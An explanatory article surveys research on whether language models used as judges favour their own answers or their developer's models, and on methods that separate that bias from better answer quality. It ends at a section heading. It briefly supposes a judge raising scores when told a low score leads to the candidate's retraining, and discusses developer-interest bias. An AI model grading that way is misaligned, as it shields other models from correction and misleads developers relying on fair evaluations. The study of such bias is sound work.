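# Bias in AI models that grade other models for their developers

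## What is an LLM judge, and what would it mean for one to be biased?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people use to score or compare the outputs of language models. The model being judged is called the candidate. People use LLM judges because much of what a chatbot produces has no answer key. A program can check a sum, but not whether a travel post is engaging, and human raters are slow and expensive. People worry about favouritism because the judge and candidate often come from the same company and are sometimes the same model.

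In this literature, a judge "favours" an answer when it scores the answer higher than its quality warrants. The word describes a pattern in the scores, whatever causes it.

### From prompt to win rate

The judge gets its task from a prompt. One prompt used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an instruction to act as an impartial judge and a list of things to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, followed by the user's question and two answers labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict for A, B or a tie.

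A rubric lists what the judge should consider, and some rubrics also describe what each grade means. Scales and definitions vary a good deal, even for the same task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at how different papers had asked LLM judges to grade the fluency of summaries from one well-known test set. The original human annotators used a scale of 1 to 5 and a definition about well-written, grammatical sentences. One later paper gave its judge a scale of 1 to 3 and its own definition, another used both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and a third used 1 to 10 with no definition. The fluency scores from these judges are therefore barely comparable. Even with a careful rubric, models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion, according to research that Chehbouni and colleagues review.

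A judge can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, instead of comparing two. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of pairs, from 15 for 6 candidates to 4,950 for 100. But single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they may drift when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference answer, which the judge sometimes writes itself. In a small test of arithmetic grading by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt contained GPT-4's own solution. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes how the judge prompt of Arena-Hard, a leaderboard, likewise has the judge write an answer before it analyses the candidates' answers. This helps with correctness, but it also means that the judge compares the candidates' answers with its own.

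Averaging a judge's verdicts gives a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to improve AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which each candidate model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, the judge outputs the probability that it prefers the candidate's, and the win rate is 100 times the mean of those probabilities. If the probabilities on four instructions were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the mean would be 0.55 and the win rate 55%. The baseline gets 50% against itself. In 2024 the baseline and the judge were both GPT-4 Turbo. If that judge overrated its own prose, the win rate of every unrelated model on the leaderboard was too low. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) notes that Arena-Hard had a similar arrangement, with a GPT-4 judge and another version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

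Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges, but a judge's score can also serve as the reward in training, the number that the training procedure increases. Bias in the judge then affects the candidate's behavior as well as its score, because the candidate learns whatever the judge over-rewards. Companies also use judges to decide which product changes to release, the setting of *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026). Developers cite judges' verdicts, including verdicts by their own models, in the reports they publish with new models.

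### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues named the practice and tested it systematically for the first time. The models they tested are long out of date, so their figures are historical, but later work still relies on them. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), had six models answer, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two candidates were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were far apart. A judge is least reliable when candidates are closely matched, which is also when a small bias can change the winner.

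It is easy to read too much into the 85% figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and found that "85% agreement" corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap between the two figures, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With two options and a chance level of 50%, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties seem to explain the rest. With ties included, the 2023 figure is 66% against a chance level of 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49, almost the same as for the judges tested in 2026.

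The 2023 paper also named three biases. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, one with verbosity bias favours longer answers, and one with self-enhancement bias, which later work mostly calls self-preference, favours its own answers. The evidence for self-enhancement bias was thin, and Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine whether it existed. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

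### Noise averages out, bias does not

A judge can be wrong in two quite different ways. Suppose its score for an answer has three parts:

score = quality + bonus for related candidates + noise

In an invented example, a judge scores two candidates. Candidate R comes from the judge's own developer and deserves 7.0 on average, while candidate U comes from another developer and deserves 7.2. The true gap, R minus U, is therefore −0.2. The judge adds 0.5 to anything from its own developer, so the measured gap will centre on −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3. Each score also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table gives the range that would contain the measured gap about 95% of the time.

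| Questions | R minus U, judge without the bonus | R minus U, judge with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.2 ± 1.1 | +0.3 ± 1.1 |
| 400 | −0.2 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| 10,000 | −0.2 ± 0.06 | +0.3 ± 0.06 |

With 25 questions, neither judge can rank the two candidates. With 10,000, both produce a clear ranking, but the judge with the bonus gets the order wrong. Adding questions reduces the noise but not the bonus, so, as Schultzberg puts it, it only makes a biased estimate more precise.

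A judge can distort a ranking when it treats some candidates differently from others. If it added 0.5 to every candidate's score, it would be lenient, but the ranking would stay the same. The order also survives when a judge only passes or fails answers, provided its error rates are the same for every candidate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A candidate that is right 50% of the time then gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 66%, so a real gain of ten points appears as six, but the order is unchanged. Now suppose the judge still passes 30% of wrong answers from its own developer's models but only 10% of those from other models. A candidate from its own developer that is right 60% of the time would score 66%, ahead of another developer's candidate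 that is right 65% of the time but scores 62%.

Repeating the test does not protect against bias. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the small model Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the worst position bias, with roughly 69% of its wins going to one of the two positions. Adding more judges also gives only limited protection, because averaging their judgements removes the errors on which they differ but keeps the ones they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about the standard defences.

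The bonus in the equation can depend on several things. A judge may overrate its own text, which is self-preference, or the text of any candidate from its developer or model line, which is family preference. Developer-interest bias is a model's tendency to give answers that favour the reputation or commercial interests of the company that made it. It could appear when a judge grades an answer about that company's products, whoever wrote the answer. A judge might also change its score because of the verdict's consequences, for instance if the prompt mentions that a low score leads to the candidate's retraining. A test that never mentions consequences would not find this kind of bonus.

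All of this assumes that someone knows the quality term. In practice, researchers substitute a gold judgment, which is a trusted verdict from an answer key, human experts or an outside panel. Separating self-preference from real quality is hard.

### Order and length can look like favouritism

Suppose a developer's script always places its own model's answer first, and the judge leans towards whatever comes first. The resulting scores look exactly like family preference. The lean can be large: in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough, either. The 2023 prompt contained that instruction, and GPT-4 still gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases when the answers swapped places, Claude-v1 in under 24%. (The two answers in that test were near-twins, both from GPT-3.5, so it was a hard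 one.)

The evidence is mixed on whether position bias persists in newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places. To remove random variation, they subtracted the share that change when the same prompt is sent twice. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. They conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from current judges.

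Other results from 2026 suggest that this is slightly too optimistic. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict depended on order in only 142 comparisons, and it had little preference for either position. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects, although it favored the two positions almost equally on MT-Bench. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could evidently spot the flaw but still chose wrongly when the designs were swapped. Position bias therefore seems to depend on both the judge and the task.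 *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as many will be when a developer compares two versions of the same model.

Position bias is easy to correct. The evaluator can run each pair in both orders and count only the wins that hold in both, or assign the order at random. Random order turns the bias into noise that averages out over more questions. Neither method removes a judge's bonus for answers from its own model family, because reordering the answers doesn't change which model wrote them.

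A judge that prefers longer answers will favor any model that writes at length, whether or not the two are related. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that on Arena-Hard, with an OpenAI model as judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o won 79.2% of its comparisons with answers averaging 696 tokens (word fragments), while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus won 60.4% with answers averaging 541 tokens. That gap could come from quality, length or the judge's kinship with GPT-4o. Length cannot explain all the results, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest win rate on the benchmark with an average of 567 tokens.

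Current judges no longer reward length in this way, and some do the reverse. Norman and colleagues found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they used only one rubric and one measure. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges marked a better answer down when it was padded. A judge may therefore now seem biased against a model's developer when it is only penalizing the model's long-winded answers.

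An evaluator can shuffle the order of candidates but not their length, so Dubois and colleagues corrected for length statistically. They fitted a regression that predicts each verdict from the candidate's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the difference in length to zero. The range for that GPT-4 model shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Such a correction may also remove some real quality, since an answer may be longer because it covers more.

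## How can favouritism be told apart from better answers?

A strong model's answers are often better than its rival's, so counting how often it picks its own answers as a judge is not enough to show self-preference. Suppose a judge solves 80% of a set of problems and its rival solves 60%, independently of each other. When only one answer is correct, the judge always picks it, and in the other cases it picks each model's answer half the time. The table shows the results for 100 such problems (the numbers are invented).

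| Who is right | Problems | Judge picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 80% × 40% = 32 | 32 |
| Only the rival | 20% × 60% = 12 | 0 |
| Both | 80% × 60% = 48 | 24 |
| Neither | 20% × 40% = 8 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one from a rival, and its own answer is better in 60 of them. A fair judge would pick itself 60 times, so a high win rate can come from bias, from better answers or from both. This problem, called the quality confound, can also hide bias. If the rival's answer were better in 60 of the pairs, a fair judge would pick itself only 40 times. A judge that picked itself 50 times would look balanced, even though it had given itself ten more wins than its answers deserved.

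To detect favouritism, a researcher needs to know how often the judge should have picked its own answers. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find this out with answer keys, panels of other models, and a control experiment that removes the judge's own answer from the comparison.

### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that a program can mark: 500 competition maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and a set of Python programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges were eleven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same rivals matters because a judge that faced weaker ones would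 deserve to win more often. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

The analysis then kept only the problems on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. From these, Chen, Wei and colleagues computed two figures:

legitimate self-preference ratio = own correct answers picked / all own answers picked

harmful self-preference propensity = own wrong answers picked / all problems that only the rival got right

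In the invented example, the judge alone was right on 32 problems and the rival alone on 12. Suppose the judge grades imperfectly and picks its own answer on 30 of the 32 and on 6 of the 12. Its legitimate ratio is 30/36, or 83%, which looks mostly fair, but its harmful propensity is 6/12, or 50%, which looks quite bad.

The real results show the same pattern. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, had a legitimate ratio of 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Across the eleven judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately (with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90) and had higher legitimate ratios. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. They add that strong models are also more likely than weaker ones to pick their own answer when it is wrong, although this pattern was weaker on the programming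 tasks.

But the legitimate ratio is weak evidence of fairness, because it depends heavily on how good the judge's answers are. Suppose a judge always picks its own answer without considering either one, and that it solves 95% of problems while its rival solves 60%. Per 100 problems, the judge alone is right on 38 and the rival alone on 3, so the judge's legitimate ratio is 38/41, or 93%. The bias shows up only in its harmful propensity, which is 100% because the judge picks itself in all 3 cases where only the rival is right.

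The harmful figure for a strong model is based on few cases, because the model makes few mistakes. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is an unweighted average over seven rivals, with 100% against five, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak rivals rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails, so some of those 100% figures are probably based on only a handful of problems.

The method also leaves out every problem on which both answers are right. Suppose the judge in the first table never picks a wrong answer over a right one but picks its own answer in every tie. It would win 88 times out of 100 instead of 60, and its harmful propensity would be zero. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing chatbots, since two good chatbots will often both give acceptable answers.

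In this study, judges that reasoned step by step before their verdict showed less harmful favouritism. Qwen2.5-14B's rate, for example, fell from 60% to 27% on MATH500. But most of the work people give to LLM judges has no answer key.

### Other models in place of the key

A different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with gold judgments from three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For each pair of answers, the majority vote of the three stands in for the truth. Their DBG score (short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is:

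DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers

The reasoning behind it starts from the kind of equation in the previous section, in which a judge's score is quality plus a bonus. Let the gap be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's. A standard model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns such differences into probabilities:

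chance that the judge picks itself = σ(gap + bonus)

chance that an unbiased judge picks the same answer = σ(gap)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The DBG score is the first chance minus the second, averaged over all instructions. It is positive if the bonus is positive.

The DBG score depends on the gap as well as the bonus. With a gap of zero, a bonus of 0.5 raises the judge's chance of picking itself from 50% to 62%, a score of 12 points. With a gap of 3, the same bonus raises it from 95% to 97%, a score of only 2 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues show that the score is roughly proportional to the average bonus when the bonus is small and unrelated to the gap. The ratio still depends on how evenly matched the two models are, so comparing scores from different pairs is risky.

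The main experiments used 500 items from each of three datasets: the AlpacaEval instructions, German-to-English translation, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One AlpacaEval comparison shows why gold judgments are useful. The gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, slightly underrating itself, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, overrating its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would appear to favour itself by 2.3 points, the difference between the two models' ratings.

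Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that large judges had DBG scores much closer to zero than small ones. When they paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the score was 41.7 points for the model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. They recommend larger models as judges.

The DBG score cannot separate a judge that favours itself from a weak model that judges at random, so the 41.7 points may not show favouritism. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference. A model with half a billion parameters may well judge more or less at random when it compares two long answers.

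Small DBG scores are also hard to interpret because of sampling error. If a judge and the gold judges disagree on a quarter of 500 items, the score has a 95% margin of about ±4 points, so the true value behind a score of 2.1 could easily be zero. The gold judges also make mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The overall win rates were close, 66% from the gold judges and 63% from the humans, but the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. About 54% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.43.

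Any bias in the gold judges shifts the DBG score in the opposite direction. If they overrate a model's answers by 3 points, that model's DBG score falls by 3. To limit this, Chen, Wang and colleagues mostly tested judges from different model families than the gold judges, and they used the majority verdict of three gold judges. This doesn't remove any bias that all three share.

### Someone else's wrong answer as a control

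Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for the coin-tossing problem. A model that could not solve a problem will often be poor at grading answers to it. If it then votes for its own wrong answer, it may just be guessing. So they kept the question and the rival's correct answer, and swapped the judge's wrong answer for a wrong answer from another model. They call this the Evaluator Quality Baseline:

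self-preference = chance of picking its own wrong answer − chance of picking another model's wrong answer

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and another model's wrong answer 35% of the time (invented numbers), 5 points are self-preference and the other 35 come from the judge being bad at grading hard problems. The harmful propensity measure used by Chen, Wei and colleagues would count both, giving 40%.

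The procedure looks for every other model whose answer to the same question also lost to the same rival. It runs each comparison in both orders, averages over these other models if there are several, and tests whether the mean difference is above zero. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments this way, including those of both Chen groups, covering 37,448 queries, nine datasets and 16 models. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and in 44% of the experiments the measured self-preference was zero or negative.

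The table gives their results for a small and a large judge from each model line. The percentage in each cell is how often the judge picked its own wrong answer. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points more often it picked its own wrong answer than another model's.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% (−1.5) | 53.9% (+2.8) | 50.1% (−0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% (+20.0) | 62.0% (+19.3) | 25.8% (+10.3) |
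| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% (−5.1) | 18.7% (−12.6) | 28.0% (−0.3) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% (−3.8) | 65.4% (+23.3) | 38.7% (+9.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% (−1.6) | 33.9% (−5.9) | 22.9% (0.0) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% (+1.4) | 43.2% (+0.9) | 41.0% (+8.4) |

(Qwen2.5-72B has 54% on MATH500 here and 86% in the original study, probably because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the judge's votes instead of counting verdicts.)

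The small judges often picked their own wrong answers, but they picked other models' wrong answers about as often. Most of the self-preference that remains after accounting for this is in the large judges. Self-preference was still statistically significant for only two of the eleven judges on MATH500, both large Qwen models, and for seven on MMLU.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is best known for the figure 89.6%, which is explained differently in its main text and its plain-language summary. In the main text, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from poor grading. In the invented example, that share would be 35/40, or 87.5%. In the plain-language summary, it is the share of reported instances in which real self-preference is absent. The detailed results fit the first reading better, since about half of the findings survived, mostly at a much smaller size.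 A large reduction is nearly inevitable with this method, because a guessing judge picks a wrong answer about half the time, so even a real bias of 10 points would be a small part of the measured total.

The control also changes which judges look biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the AlpacaEval answers and gold votes that Chen, Wang and colleagues released, so the two methods can be compared on the same pairings with Llama-3.1-70B.

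| Judge | DBG score | Picks its own losing answer | Surplus over a stranger's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 points | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 points | 24.9% | +9.2 points |

The smallest model chose between answers at random, or nearly so, and its very large DBG score contains no measurable self-preference. The larger judge does favour its own losing answers, even though its DBG score is near zero.

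A judge's DBG score can be small even when it has a strong bias, as a formula from Roytburg and colleagues makes clear. They split the gap between how often a judge picks itself and how often it should into two parts:

bias = (share of own answers that are worse × how often the judge picks them) − (share that are better × how often the judge passes them over)

Suppose a judge's answer is better than the rival's in 90% of comparisons. The judge still picks its own answer 80% of the time when that answer is worse, and it picks the rival's 5% of the time when its own is better. Its undeserved wins are then 10% × 80% = 8% of all comparisons, and the deserved wins it misses are 90% × 5% = 4.5%, so the bias is 3.5 percentage points. This largely reconciles the two Chen groups, one of which found more bias in strong judges and the other less. Strong judges vote wrongly at a higher rate when their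 own answer is worse, but they have the worse answer less often.

The control also has weaknesses. It assumes that the judge's wrong answer and the other model's are equally wrong, but it checks only that both lost to the same rival. This assumption may have failed for the news summaries. GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries about 18 points less often than other models' losing summaries on one news dataset, and 23 points less often on another. The other models were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model built on Llama-3.1-405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries could easily have been better than GPT-4's, in which case the negative figures are weak evidence about whether GPT-4 favours itself.

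Roytburg and colleagues tested the assumption on the tasks with answer keys by repeating the analysis twice, first with only the two strangers closest to the judge in accuracy, then with only those strangers that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. The second check matters because a model that believes the answer is 12 may vote for any response that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average surplus over the three tasks fell from 13 points to 8 under both checks, so shared mistakes explain some of it but not all. The estimate for Llama-3.3-70B is not very precise, since it ranged from 2 to 13 points depending on the choice of strangers. Some samples are also small, such as the 20 examples behind the result for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

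On open-ended tasks, the method still requires a judgment about which answers are worse. Roytburg and colleagues used LLM judges for this, including the same three gold judges on AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA, so the method shares the weaknesses of gold judgments. They also applied the control to judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some and increased it in others.

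Some self-preference remains after all of these checks. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scores positive on every method. In the answer-key study, it picked its own wrong answer 71% of the time on MATH500. Its DBG score on AlpacaEval was 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Its surplus over other models' wrong answers was 12 points on MATH500, 17 on MMLU and 12 on AlpacaEval. All three judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA still had a surplus of 9 to 12 points.

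Even so, the effect on a win rate can be modest. In the example at the start of this section, only 12 problems in 100 gave the judge a chance to pick its own wrong answer over a right one. A surplus of 20 points on those would add 2.4 undeserved wins and move the win rate from 60% to about 62%, which would matter mainly when the candidates are closely matched. This estimate leaves out the 56 ties, where a bias could distort the win rate far more and neither the answer keys nor the control would detect it.

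### Judges from 2026

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked a medical search service. The eight included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two models from each of four developers. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The main measure compares rankings of the same answer:

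answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer fourth and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is +1. The bias averaged +1.22 places, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

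Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing better answers does not raise a model's score on this measure. Random ranking cannot explain the result either. It would place every answer in the middle of the list on average, which would raise weak answers and lower strong ones. But even the models with the strongest answers ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

The seven other judges are not neutral, since each has its own answer in the list. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the others down, which makes those look underrated by outsiders. The size of this effect follows from simple arithmetic. If each judge lifts its own answer by m places on average, the other seven answers drop by m/7 each, so the measure comes out as m + m/7. A measured value of 1.22 then means a lift of about 1.07 places, so most of the bias remains. Each judge's seven outsiders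 also include one model from the same developer, which could hide part of the bias if judges favour their relatives as well. (The quality confound affects tests of family preference too, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats quality adjustment as central there.)

The measure cannot separate bias from a difference in standards. One model might give more weight to completeness than the others do, both when it writes answers and when it ranks them. It would then rank its own answers higher than the consensus does, even if it applied the same standard to every answer. Physicians might agree with its standard or with that of the other judges, and a comparison among LLM judges cannot settle which. The practical problem is much the same for a developer who wants a fair ranking, because the judge still ranks its own answers higher than the other judges would.

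In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference on average after controlling for quality. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a pool of 200 ready-made story elements, each a single sentence about an event, character, setting or style. Each model repeatedly chose 20 elements for a story, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Since no model wrote any text, the judges had no writing style to recognise. The selections still differed enough between models for a simple classifier to identify the source 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

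In the raw scores, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, and GPT-5.5's was 0.86. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are, and looked for an extra effect when judge and selector were the same model. With all ten judges, the effect was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same two scores. A judge like that can seem to overrate itself because it doesn't mark its own selections down when other judges do.

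When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was still not significant, but the effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some judges may well overrate their own selections while others underrate theirs, since opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

The two studies are compatible if the bias depends mostly on how an answer is written, because Ansari and colleagues tested full written answers and Chae and colleagues removed the writing. That would fit the proposal that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that explanation, and a list of story elements is very different from what most LLM judges grade.

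Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They used pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally when the source was hidden. The label "your own selection" produced scores 0.43 points higher than "another language model", and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, though for GPT-5.5 the gap came only from lower scores for selections labelled as another model's. When Ansari and colleagues showed their judges the real names of the models, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The wording may explain the difference, because a judge has to connect a model name with itself but does not have to do this with "your own".

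## Do judges favour models from their own developer?

The most convenient judge for a developer's new model is often one it already has, usually an older relative. Because this judge isn't grading its own answers, a test for self-preference alone would miss any bias towards the new model. The relevant bias is family preference, in which a judge favours other models from its own developer. It can also distort more of a ranking. If a developer has six models on a leaderboard and one of them is the judge, family preference can raise the scores of the other five, while self-preference can raise only the judge's own.

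### The same candidate under two judges

A judge's preference for models from its own developer is easy to measure wrongly. In this invented example, developers A and B each have one judge model and one candidate model, and both judges compare the two candidates.

| | Candidate A wins | Candidate B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 30% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% |

Reading across each row, the obvious method, mixes a judge's bias with differences in the candidates' quality. Judge A looks very biased because it picks its relative 40 points more often than the rival, while judge B looks biased against its relative because it picks it 20 points less often. But both judges prefer candidate A, which is probably just the better model, and its quality would raise judge A's figure and lower judge B's.

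Reading down the columns avoids this, because each column covers a single candidate and so the candidate's quality cancels out. Candidate A wins 70% of the time with its relative as judge and 60% with the other judge. For candidate B, the figures are 40% and 30%, so each candidate gains 10 points from having its relative as judge.

*Who Judges Matters* sets this out algebraically:

judge's support for a candidate = 50% + candidate's strength + match between judge and candidate

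In the example, candidate A's strength is +15 points and candidate B's is −15. The match term is +5 when the judge and candidate share a developer and −5 when they don't. The row comparison gives 2 × (15 + 5) = 40 for judge A and 2 × (−15 + 5) = −20 for judge B. The column comparison gives 2 × 5 = 10 for both, because the strength term cancels.

Without a gold judgment, the column method still can't show which judge is biased. With only two families, the two gains are always equal, since every win that candidate A gains is one that candidate B loses. If candidate A deserves 60% of the wins, judge B is fair and judge A accounts for all 10 points. If it deserves 70%, judge A is fair and judge B accounts for them.

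### Four open-weight families

*Who Judges Matters* applied the column method to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, four model families from different developers. The candidates answered 194 prompts from three chatbot test sets. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared all six pairs of candidates in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each candidate got half a win.

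In the table, the lift is the column comparison and the row score is the misleading one.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same lift, even though the Qwen judge looks strongly biased by row score and the Yi judge looks almost perfectly fair. Row scores mostly reflect how good the candidates are, with a correlation of 0.95. The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

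Llama's lift may come mostly from the other judges. Support is zero-sum, so when the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges favour their own relatives, they give less support to Llama's candidate, and the Llama judge's support for it looks high by comparison. If each judge takes its bonus evenly from the other three families, this effect accounts for about 2 of Llama's 3.4 points, and only about 1.3 come from the Llama judge. The same calculation leaves 6 to 7 points for each of the other three, so the evidence that they favour their own families is much stronger.

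As with self-preference, the lift could reflect standards that a judge shares with the candidates it favours. To test whether quality explained the lift, *Who Judges Matters* added blind human verdicts to a regression, and the effect of shared family hardly changed (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds). This is only moderate evidence that quality isn't the explanation, because the two human raters agreed on just 266 of 400 comparisons. However, the effect shrank by 61% when the paper adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge.

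A lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on leaderboards. In a 2026 snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points. The lift may be an underestimate, because the judges gave contradictory verdicts on 55% of pairs and each of those pairs counts as a draw. Among the consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but that subset contains far more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma and may not be typical.

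The study also measured how often the winner depends on the panel, the group of judges whose verdicts are combined. It compared other panels' outcomes with those of a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because judges differ in other ways too. A panel with only a Gemma judge disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, but mainly because Gemma so often picked whichever answer came first.

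All four model lines date from 2024, and the study included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. Without the Qwen judge, the average falls from 6.7 points to 3.7.

### Human scores as the yardstick

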